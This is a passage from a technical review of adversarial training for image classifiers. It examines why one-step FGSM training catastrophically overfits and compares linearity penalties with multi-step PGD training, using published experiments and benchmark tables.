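Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found a longer lead. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. In three runs, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. The two leads come from different measures and training schedules, so their lengths can't be compared, but the order of events is the same. Measurements taken once per epoch mostly miss the lead. Statistics that Pan computed from published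 per-epoch curves gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapsed runs.

Healthy networks also become more nonlinear, however, so nonlinearity is not necessarily the cause of the collapse just because it comes first. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tracked the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it rose at a similar rate during the first epochs of FGSM and PGD training. Under PGD it then levelled off, while under FGSM it increased sharply as the network collapsed. The early rise is therefore not enough to cause a collapse, and only the PGD attack was strong enough to stop it.

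### Images on which the attack backfires

Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, call an attacked training image abnormal if the attack step lowered its loss, as the move to (1, 1) does in the two-pixel example. In their run with a random start at 16/255, a few abnormal examples existed before the collapse, and the loss was more nonlinear around them than around normal examples. Their number grew 19-fold in epoch 9, when the collapse began, and reached about 66 times its earlier level in epoch 10. Within epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 batches.

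Lin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a slightly distorted loss surface produces a few abnormal examples, training on them distorts the surface further, and the added distortion produces more of them. When they removed the abnormal examples from training, the collapse was delayed but not prevented. It therefore seems that training on abnormal examples speeds up the collapse but something else starts it.

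Teymourian and colleagues found that the share of abnormal examples rose only after accuracy under FGSM and PGD had separated. Some delay follows from the definition. Let r be the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ from their step-size formula, which is 1 for a straight loss and falls as the loss bends downwards. For a quadratic loss, a step of length α changes the loss by

α‖g‖₁ · (1 + r)/2.

The step overshoots the best point once r is below 0, but the attacked image becomes abnormal, with a loss below its starting value, only when r is below −1. In the two-pixel example r is −4, which gives 1.2 × (−3)/2 = −1.8, the change found earlier. As r falls, the gradient therefore turns well before the image becomes abnormal. Finding a few abnormal examples before the collapse is consistent with finding a surge of them after it.

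Lin and colleagues' remedy, abnormal adversarial examples regularization (AAER), penalises these examples directly. It multiplies their share of the batch by a weighted sum of two quantities: how far their loss fell, and how much more their class scores moved than normal examples' scores did. The share makes the penalty stronger as abnormal examples multiply, but gradient descent cannot act on it directly, since a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Lin and colleagues report that AAER prevents the collapse even at large radii and needs no extra backward passes. But it failed when Teymourian and colleagues tried it with its recommended settings on PathMNIST, a set of colon tissue images in nine classes, where the network had 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack.

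### Epsilon overfitting

The best-supported of the three claims is that a curved loss makes the one-step attack miss. Teymourian and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, let it collapse, and attacked it at radii other than the training radius of 8/255. The table compares it with a network trained against ten-step PGD.

| Test radius | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
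|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

The PGD-trained network becomes steadily less accurate as the radius grows, but the collapsed network is far more accurate at 5/255 than at 3/255. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network resists perturbations about as long as those used in training but fails against shorter ones in the same direction. Their plots of the loss along the FGSM direction show a bump close to the image and a flat region further out. The shape is similar on CIFAR-10 and two medical datasets, whereas ordinary training produces no consistent shape.

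The network resists perturbations of a range of lengths. Its accuracy peaks somewhat below the training radius and is still 58% at 9/255. But when Teymourian and colleagues trained at larger radii, the peak moved to larger perturbations, as expected if the network is adapting to the training step.

The bump can also make a weak multi-step attack fail. On Pan's collapsed networks, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke them. Three such steps move a pixel by at most 6/255, and Teymourian and colleagues also found unexpectedly high accuracy under FGSM at about that distance. In one experiment by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, on modified images from 100 ImageNet classes, even their usual PGD attack found no adversarial examples after the collapse, but AutoAttack did.

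### Why the loss becomes curved

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked in the training data for the origin of the curvature. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, using a different pattern for each class. Each pattern changes every pixel by +β or −β, so β can be compared directly with the attack radius ε. They then trained a PreActResNet-18 with FGSM on the modified images.

FGSM training did not collapse on the original images at radii of 4/255 and 6/255. It did collapse on the modified images, but only when the pattern's strength β was close to the radius ε. A much weaker pattern made no difference, and a much stronger one produced a robust network. Similar collapses occurred on other datasets, including SVHN and CIFAR-100, and with a larger network.

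The size of β relative to ε suggests why. If β is much smaller than ε, an attacker can replace one class's pattern with another's, so the pattern is useless for robust classification. If β is much larger, the pattern survives any attack and the network can classify from it alone. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the attacker can reduce a pattern pixel from +8/255 to +2/255. The pattern keeps its sign but only a quarter of its strength, so the rest of the image can easily mask it. A robust network then has to combine the pattern with the ordinary content of the image.

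To find out which features the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested them at these values on images with the right pattern, with no pattern, and with the pattern of another class. A network with ordinary training was nearly perfect with the right pattern and close to chance without it, so it used only the pattern. A PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the image. The FGSM-trained network also used both until it collapsed around epoch 8. Its accuracy on images without the right pattern then fell, so it had gone back to relying on the pattern alone.

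Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the network becomes more nonlinear in order to combine easy features with harder, more robust ones. The added nonlinearity then lets the network defeat FGSM. Once FGSM fails, training no longer requires robustness, and the network drops the harder features. They call the collapse a learning shortcut. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), similarly attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which its method disrupts by perturbing the weights during training. The thesis also contains the work on abnormal examples.

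The best evidence for this chain is a control experiment. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed from each image everything that overlapped with the patterns, then added the patterns. The image could no longer mask the pattern, so the network did not need to combine the two. None of the settings they tried led to a collapse, and curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD training. Because they changed the suspected cause of the curvature, this is stronger evidence than a correlation in time.

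It is less certain that natural images cause the collapse in the same way. Curvature follows a similar course on unmodified CIFAR-10, and removing high-frequency detail from its images let FGSM training reach 47.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with zero on the originals. The same filter did not help at 16/255. These experiments on natural images support the claim that image content can determine whether a collapse occurs, which is weaker than the claim by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues that features are likely the primary trigger across datasets.

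### Preventing the collapse with noise

If lost linearity causes the collapse, methods that prevent the collapse should keep the loss closer to linear even when they do not penalise nonlinearity. N-FGSM is a good test because it has no such penalty. It adds unclipped noise of up to 2ε per pixel, then takes an FGSM step of ε. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that N-FGSM and GradAlign both prevented the collapse on the images with added patterns, though some values of β required stronger settings. Curvature fell as they strengthened either method.

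This is consistent with the causal claim but does not show how the noise lowers the curvature. The noise does not do this by shortening the perturbation, since the root-mean-square change to a pixel with the noise is √(4/3 + 1) · ε ≈ 1.53ε, larger than the 0.89ε for the clipped random start.

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the benefit of noise to the variety it adds to the attack. FGSM always lands on a corner of the box at a fixed distance from the image, so a network can learn to have a low loss there, and noise makes this harder. The variety must be almost entirely in the direction of the step rather than its length, because over 3,072 pixel values the noise almost cancels along the direction of the attack. The average movement in that direction is therefore ε, give or take about 2%.

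### SORA's adaptive step

SORA also has no linearity penalty. It starts from a random point and gives every pixel its own step length, drawn evenly between 0 and a limit α*. After each batch, Teymourian and colleagues update a running average v of the ratio r, with a weight of 0.05 on the newest value. They then set the limit for the next batch to

α* = min( 2ε, 0.02/(1 − v) ),

or to 2ε if v is 1 or more, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. At ε = 8/255, the limit stays at its maximum of 16/255 as long as v is above about 0.68. If v falls to 0, the limit drops to about 5/255. The rule adds almost no computation, but it makes each batch's step length depend on earlier batches and slightly older weights.

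On CIFAR-10 the limit stayed at its maximum except in a few early batches. SORA was then in effect another way to add noise, and it performed like N-FGSM, with 48.64% accuracy under ten-step PGD compared with 48.73%. On PathMNIST, where the limit changed constantly, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. Removing the adaptive rule cut SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random step lengths per pixel left it at 45.35%. Stepping the right distance therefore mattered far more in this test than the variety that Teymourian and colleagues emphasized.

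SORA changes the attack and does not force the loss to be linear. Teymourian and colleagues report that PertAlign was lower on average on PathMNIST than on CIFAR-10, but the network still didn't collapse. A less linear loss therefore seems to be tolerable if the attack accounts for it, which suggests that nonlinearity leads to collapse by making the attack fail.

Linearity penalties had mixed results on the same dataset. GradAlign failed at all five penalty weights that Teymourian and colleagues tried, from 0.2 to 1.0, with at most 8.65% accuracy under ten-step PGD. ELLE reached 38.8% to 44.2% over a wide range of weights. GradAlign's failure does not refute the claim that preserving linearity prevents the collapse, because accuracy alone does not show whether these networks kept their gradients aligned. The weights may also have been too small, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion needed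 a weight of 2 at their largest CIFAR-10 radii.

### Drift in the weights

Pan describes the same collapse as a movement of the weights. During FGSM training, Pan saved the current weights every 100 batches together with their running average, a slowly changing copy that gives each new set of weights a share of 0.05%. Within 100 batches, the current weights changed as follows:

| Measured on the current weights | Before | After |
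|---|---|---|
| Cosine between training-attack and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |

The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout, with a cosine between 0.75 and 0.83. Pan had to recompute the averaged network's batch-normalisation statistics before testing it, because it performed at chance level with outdated statistics.

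Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within ±7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths that ended in a collapsed network, PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms. Pan infers that the training loss barely opposes the drift, so random training noise carries the current weights out of the robust region while the averaged weights barely move.

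The drift may not be random. Pan's training recipe uses label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network to spread some probability over the wrong classes. With the usual form of label smoothing, the loss cannot fall below about 1.44, and it is 2.30 when the network gives all ten classes equal probability. A change of 7.5% at a loss of 1.8 is 0.14, or about a sixth of that range, so the path is less flat than the percentage suggests.

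The robustness of the averaged weights also has a simpler explanation. The most recent 100 batches contribute only about 5% of the average, so it would lag behind a sudden collapse whatever the cause. Pan argues that averaging cancels the drift, but this assumes a stationary displacement for the average and a steadily growing one for the current weights. If the weights follow a random walk, their average over the whole walk also wanders, with about a third of the endpoint's variance. In the published training runs that Pan examined, the average later collapsed too in 4 of 11 cases on CIFAR-10 and all 9 on CIFAR-100.

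Pan accepts that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that pulls the average along with it. But the measurements of the flat path come from plain FGSM training, and a persistent bias means that something is pushing the weights towards the collapse. Tramèr and colleagues' explanation, that one-step training rewards a network for defeating its own attack, would explain that push.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

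Pan's remedy is to replace the current weights with their average when robustness starts to fall. After each epoch, the method measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images and makes the replacement if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. It waits three epochs between replacements and allows at most five. Pan chose 8 points because accuracy in healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first epoch of a collapse it dropped by at least 9.6.

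The reset needs a robust average to return to, so Pan combines it with penalties on the difference between the class scores of clean and attacked images. Without resets, this training collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With resets, none of four collapsed, but four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate. A reset occurred in only one of those four runs, and one of the two seeds that had collapsed before did not collapse this time, even without a reset. Pan notes that even adding measurements to a run can change which seeds collapse, so some of the improvement may be luck.

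One run gives clearer evidence. With the threshold at 8 points, the reset came after the first abnormal epoch and the run recovered. With the threshold at 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended with about 8% accuracy under AutoAttack. A reset at a fixed epoch, without any detection, also rescued this run. Returning to the penalised loss after the collapse, without a reset, did not, so the position of the weights matters. In plain FGSM training, resets did not restore full robustness.

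### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Exploding curvature, misaligned gradients and abnormal examples are the same bending of the loss, seen in its second derivatives, gradients and values respectively. The feature account concerns an earlier stage, when the network acquires the curvature, and the weight account describes where the weights go. The weights could drift along a nearly flat path because the network stops using hard features that FGSM no longer forces it to use.

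The accounts disagree about the early rise in curvature. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues consider it useful because the network needs the nonlinearity to extract robust features. GradAlign and ELLE are designed to suppress nonlinearity throughout training. If Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues are right, a strong penalty on nonlinearity should reduce accuracy somewhat even when it prevents the collapse, which is consistent with GradAlign's lower accuracy compared with multi-step training.

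Studies also disagree about whether all images lose robustness at once during the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues use the same step limit for all images, partly because Wong and colleagues had described the collapse as sudden and universal. Pan tracked 1,000 images through the collapse and found that 16% of those initially robust lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median. Images that the network classified correctly by only a small margin tended to lose robustness first, and the order was similar in a separately trained network. This is more consistent with Lin and colleagues' report of a few abnormal examples before the collapse than with a simultaneous failure.

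### An experiment that could separate cause from symptom

Most of the methods above act from the start of training, so they change much more than linearity. A sharper test would copy a network just after its gradient alignment starts to fall and continue training each copy on the same batches in a different way:

- with FGSM alone, as the control;
- with FGSM and a linearity penalty;
- with ten-step PGD and no penalty;
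- with random noise in place of the attack.

If nonlinearity causes the collapse by making FGSM ineffective, the penalty should prevent the collapse, and so should PGD, even while the loss is still strongly curved. Random noise should let robustness decline without the sharp rise in curvature, because training no longer includes an attack that the network could learn to resist. If nonlinearity is only a symptom, the penalised copy should lose its robustness even though its gradients remain aligned. The experiment would need many copies from several networks, since small changes to a run can determine whether it collapses. It should also record the size of the gradient in every copy, because a penalty that shrinks the gradient could preserve robustness for reasons other than linearity.

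## Do linearity penalties match multi-step adversarial training?

The papers that introduced CURE, LLR and GradAlign each report robustness close to that of multi-step adversarial training. Published comparisons often change more than the training method, however, and the other changes can matter more than the method does. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, blame differences in architecture, training recipe and extra training images, and each of these can move robust accuracy a long way:

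- On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and an adversarially trained Swin Transformer with 56.16%.
- On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Pan and Yao got 44.33% from multi-step training of a ResNet-18, and 50.49% when they also averaged the weights over the course of training.
- In the CIFAR-10 results that Croce and Hein published in 2020, the two highest scores, 59.53% and 56.03%, came from methods that add training data. The best network without extra images or pre-training had 53.42%.

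A fair comparison of linearity penalties with multi-step adversarial training keeps the architecture, recipe, training images and radius the same, and uses a strong attack such as AutoAttack. It also has to report training time and clean accuracy, because most methods can trade some clean accuracy for robustness. Training time should arguably include tuning. Teymourian and colleagues object that several fast methods need a separate search for good settings on each dataset and network, which uses up the computation they were meant to save.

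### CURE and LLR under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein attacked the CURE and LLR networks that the methods' developers had trained. This independently checks the published scores, but the networks still differ in architecture and training recipe. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 8/255, except for the TRADES network, where the radius is 0.031 (about 7.9/255).

| Training | Network | Clean | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
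|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| FGSM, random start | ResNet-18 | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| CURE | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| LLR | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| PGD, stopped early | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |

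CURE does not match multi-step training here. Its larger network's robust accuracy is 5.5 points lower than that of the network Mądry and colleagues trained, and its clean accuracy is about four points lower. The two ResNet-18 rows make a closer comparison, and there one-step training from a random start gave 9.5 points more robust accuracy than CURE and higher clean accuracy. CURE's robustness is real, though, since the gradient-free Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks, leaving the larger CURE network with 47.69% accuracy.

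LLR is the one case in which AutoAttack did not lower the published accuracy, probably because the multi-targeted attack of Qin and colleagues already ran 180 searches per image. Croce and Hein found that a single targeted attack reduced LLR's accuracy to 52.85%, and that AutoAttack's other three attacks fooled the network on only one more test image.

LLR leads the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues by 8.8 points, but it has no lead over better-tuned baselines. TRADES is 0.2 points ahead of LLR. The last network in the table, which Rice, Wong and Kolter trained with PGD and stopped before its robustness on test images began to decline, is 0.6 points ahead. By a rough count of layers and widths, the early-stopped network has about five times as many weights as LLR's network, and the TRADES network has about 30% more. LLR also has slightly higher clean accuracy than either. So LLR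 was competitive with the best multi-step training of 2020 and may have been a little better for its size. It did not take less compute, since Qin and colleagues trained the LLR network with 15 inner steps.

The multi-step baseline has improved considerably since then. Pan and Yao's ResNet-18, trained with averaged weights, reaches 50.49%, compared with the 49.79% Qin and colleagues got from adversarial training of a much larger WideResNet-40-8. LLR's three-point lead over that 49.79% baseline is smaller than the gain from weight averaging alone. Averaging might also improve LLR, so this does not settle which method is better, but it makes the original lead weak evidence for the penalty.

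Qin and colleagues also argued that LLR loses less accuracy than adversarial training when the attack gets stronger. The AutoAttack results do not support this as a general rule. When the attack changed from the cross-entropy version of PGD to all four attacks, accuracy fell by 2.9 points for LLR, 0.7 for the network of Mądry and colleagues, 2.2 for TRADES, 3.2 for CURE and 3.6 for the early-stopped network.

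### Penalising the size of the gradient

The ImageNet experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues comes closer to a fair test. They trained one Swin Transformer with the gradient penalty described earlier and another against three-step PGD, starting from the same pretrained weights and using almost the same recipe. The gap between the two models under AutoAttack grows with the perturbation radius.

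| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The PGD network was trained only at 4/255, so its scores at the smaller radii may understate what PGD training can do there. At 4/255 the gap is 4.5 points. Training for 30 more epochs with a larger penalty weight reduced it to 3.6, but clean accuracy fell to about 76.3%.

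The robustness does not seem to come from gradient masking. Doubling the number of steps in the AutoAttack gradient searches fooled the network on only 0.02% more images. Adversarial examples made on the PGD-trained network were also weaker than those computed from the network's own gradients. The network's accuracy was 63.59% on the former and about 54% on the latter.

The penalty saves a modest amount of computation. A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty and 2.94 seconds with three-step PGD, consistent with five passes through the network against eight. By the same count, two-step PGD needs six passes and one-step training four, so two-step training would be the natural comparison at a similar amount of computation. The comparison includes one-step training from a random start, which collapsed after about 43 of 100 epochs. Just before that, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was only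 0.8 points lower than that of the network with the gradient penalty. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, by contrast, had seen no collapse at this radius on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

The two Swin networks have nearly the same local geometry at the clean images. The table gives averages for both and for an ordinary network. Curvature relative to slope is the ratio that Srinivas and colleagues use, and the last column is ELLE's squared error.

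| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Curvature relative to slope | Linearity error (ELLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ | 0.0036 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 0.000019 |
| Three-step PGD | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 | 0.000008 |

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues remark that the PGD-trained network has slightly higher relative curvature than the one with the penalty, but the difference is too small to mean anything. Each average has a standard error of about 0.03 over 3,200 images, and the order was reversed in a second sample of 1,000 images. More importantly, two networks with equal slope and curvature at the clean images differ by 4.5 points under attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the similar curvature profiles of CURE and adversarial training as a sign that they work in the same way, and this result weakens that inference.

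The networks differ at points farther from the clean image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that, along a straight line from each clean image towards its attacked version, the gradient and relative curvature grew faster in the penalised network than in the PGD-trained one. ELLE's measure, which samples points throughout the ε-box, is more than twice as high for the penalised network. A penalty at the clean image constrains the loss surface only there, so the loss can bend upwards farther out, whereas PGD training evaluates the loss at the points the attacker reaches. This also fits the widening gap at larger radii.

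Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried SiLU, a second smooth activation function, in addition to the ReLU and GELU versions of ResNet-50 described earlier. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty | Three-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

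With either smooth activation, the penalty comes within three points of PGD training and has slightly higher clean accuracy. Even the smooth networks failed to train with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high an initial learning rate.

On CIFAR-10, the same penalty comes close to multi-step training only when the multi-step baseline is weak. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 with the penalty and report 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.05% for their three-step PGD network. But that PGD network has only 69.81% clean accuracy. Pan and Yao's multi-step ResNet-18 has 82.36% clean accuracy and 50.49% robust accuracy, which puts the gradient penalty about 11 points behind in robust accuracy and 4.6 points behind in clean accuracy. The training recipes differ, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the 2.5 points from the first comparison is far too small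 an estimate.

Another penalty in the paper constrains the gradient's direction but not its size, rewarding the network when the gradient of a class score lines up with the edges in the image. The Swin Transformer trained this way reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of the accuracy of PGD training. GradAlign also constrains only direction, but it gives no significant robustness without training on attacked images, so the choice of direction seems to matter.

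### Low-curvature networks and activations

Three other lines of work test low curvature more directly but provide little evidence under strong attacks. The low-curvature networks of Srinivas and colleagues came within 2.3 points of adversarial training on CIFAR-100, but only against PGD with the short perturbations discussed earlier.

Ma and colleagues claim in their abstract that SOAR greatly improves robustness on CIFAR-10 and SVHN against PGD that maximizes the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein found that evaluating with this attack can badly overestimate robustness, so the claim is not enough to show that SOAR matches multi-step adversarial training.

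*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) recommends low-curvature activation functions as an addition to multi-step training, not a replacement for it. In the ResNet-50 results above, replacing ReLU in PGD training raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0 point with GELU and 1.8 points with SiLU, and clean accuracy stayed within about a point. That is a small improvement to the method that the penalties were supposed to match.

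### Rising curvature during multi-step training

The loss surface becomes more curved during multi-step training. Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, link this to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps increasing on the training images but falls on test images. The fall usually begins when the learning rate is first reduced, about halfway through training. It is much slower than in catastrophic overfitting, and the network keeps most of its robustness.

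Li and Spratling's explanation starts from a second-order approximation of the loss. Under this approximation, minimising the loss on an attacked image amounts to minimising the clean loss plus a term that depends on the gradient, the Hessian and the perturbation. Adversarial training therefore implicitly penalises steep and curved losses, and a weak perturbation weakens this penalty. They measure an attack's strength as the increase in loss it causes, divided by the increase that 50-step PGD causes. During training, this ratio fell as the input curvature rose, for both FGSM and ten-step PGD.

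Two experiments test whether training on weaker attacks raises curvature and whether higher curvature weakens attacks. The first trained a robust network for one more epoch on attacks weakened by shrinking the PGD perturbations or reversing some of their signs. Weaker perturbations led to higher curvature. The second varied the curvature, partly by adding random noise to a network's weights. FGSM and ten-step PGD both became less effective as curvature rose, and FGSM weakened faster. Together the results suggest a feedback loop, in which curvature weakens the attack and a weaker attack allows more curvature. The second experiment is less convincing because random noise in the weights changes much more than curvature.

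Curvature is also only part of the explanation. Li and Spratling found that subtracting part of the clean loss from the training objective narrowed the gap between training and test images. They conclude that fitting the clean images is the root cause of robust overfitting, and that the weakening implicit penalty makes it worse.

If rising curvature causes the decline, a curvature penalty should make the decline smaller. The study added several penalties to one-step and ten-step training of a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for the best checkpoint and at the end of training, and clean accuracy for the best checkpoint. Curvature is the sum of the 20 largest absolute eigenvalues of the input Hessian at the end of training.

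| Training | Clean | Robust, best | Robust, end | Curvature | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 83.51% | 41.77% | 34.19% | 0.230 | 0.047 |
| One-step + CURE | 81.32% | 44.18% | 39.33% | 0.018 | 0.162 |
| One-step + GradAlign | 80.73% | 41.03% | 33.95% | 0.074 | 0.162 |
| One-step + AdvLC | 81.06% | 47.07% | 42.71% | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Ten-step PGD | 83.40% | 46.50% | 40.42% | 0.117 | 0.326 |
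| Ten-step PGD + CURE | 80.65% | 46.24% | 42.38% | 0.020 | 0.445 |
| Ten-step PGD + GradAlign | 81.52% | 45.01% | 38.96% | 0.063 | 0.445 |
| Ten-step PGD + AdvLC | 81.16% | 48.73% | 45.11% | 0.033 | 0.337 |

CURE reduced the decline in ten-step training from 6.1 points to 3.9, so curvature probably contributes to robust overfitting. But the best checkpoint did not improve, and stopping ten-step training early does slightly better than adding CURE. In one-step training, CURE raised the best score by 2.4 points and took half the time of ten-step PGD, but ten-step PGD was still 2.3 points more robust. This comparison is fairer than CURE's original test because every row uses the same network, schedule and attack. It also favours CURE a little, since Li and Spratling tuned its weight and replaced its short step with a full FGSM step that worked better.

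The curvature column is evidence against the idea that low curvature can substitute for attack steps. At the end of training, one-step training with CURE had about a sixth of the curvature of ten-step PGD and a smaller gradient, but its robust accuracy was 1.1 points lower. GradAlign likewise cut the curvature of one-step training to a third without improving robustness. One-step training did not collapse here, so GradAlign had little to fix.

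AdvLC, Li and Spratling's own method, performed better than the linearity penalties. It penalises the differences between a network's scores for the clean and the attacked image, counting only the largest tenth in each batch. One-step training with AdvLC took a sixth of the time of ten-step PGD training and gave slightly higher robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower. Like You and Lee's quadratic bound, AdvLC limits how much an attack can change the scores and needs no double backpropagation.

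Averaging the weights also helped. Ten-step PGD with AdvLC and averaged weights reached 50.55% and declined by only 0.8 points. Li and Spratling chose the best checkpoints by their accuracy on test images, which slightly inflates the best scores.

### Fast and multi-step training in 2026

Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase. They used each method to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has smaller images and fewer classes than ImageNet. Each run lasts 100 epochs with the same optimiser and data augmentation and no additional images. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a method that collapses late in training can still score well.

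The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, clean accuracy, and training time on CIFAR-10. LIET is a one-step method that removes label information from training to prevent the collapse. The last row is Pan's method with the resets described earlier, tested under the same protocol.

| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 1.93 |
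| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 1.95 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 1.56 |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 0.82 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 0.53 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 0.54 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 0.72 |
| Score penalties with resets | – | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 1.05 |

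Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training. This holds against the first row of their table, multi-step PGD without weight averaging, but that is the wrong baseline. They say that they applied averaging to every method, yet the table lists multi-step PGD both with and without it. With averaging, multi-step PGD beats the best other method in their CIFAR-10 results by 0.4 points.

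GradAlign's robust accuracy is 2.5 points below that reference on CIFAR-10, 1.5 points below on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 points below on Tiny-ImageNet. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is three points lower, and it takes 80% as long to train. N-FGSM, which only adds noise, is almost as robust as GradAlign on the two CIFAR datasets and more robust on Tiny-ImageNet, in about a third of the time. A linearity penalty therefore offers little advantage at this radius, although it may be more useful at larger ones.

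ELLE's results are unstable. Its average AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Accuracy under 50-step PGD averaged 47.19%, almost 15 points higher than under AutoAttack, so the failed run probably also has misleading gradients. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the runs agree, ELLE is about one point behind multi-step PGD training.

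Pan's method comes closest to multi-step training, scoring 50.45% on CIFAR-10 against 50.49%. The spread between runs is about 0.2 points, so the two are tied. Pan's method takes 1.05 hours, a little over half the time of multi-step PGD. On CIFAR-100 it leads by 0.25 points, about two and a half standard errors.

That lead is less secure than the statistics suggest. Pan tuned the penalty strengths separately for each dataset, using small sweeps scored with attacks from AutoAttack. The protocol suggests that the sweeps used the test images, which would favour the new method. Slightly lowering the strength of one penalty gave a CIFAR-100 score of 26.6%, below the multi-step reference. Pan took the baselines from the benchmark without retuning them, and the main comparison leaves out clean accuracy. The benchmark, LIET and the new method also share an author. The code is public, so another group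 could repeat the comparison.

The method penalises the squared difference between the scores for clean and attacked images, and also the nuclear norm of those differences over a batch, which Pan uses to stop the changes from concentrating in a few directions. Pan describes the squared difference as an estimate of the network's slope along the attack, so it would be large even on a perfectly linear surface. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet the resets never happened, and the gains there came from the penalties alone. The fast method with the best case for matching multi-step training thus limits how far the scores move, as do AdvLC and the bound from You and Lee, and has no term aimed specifically at curvature.

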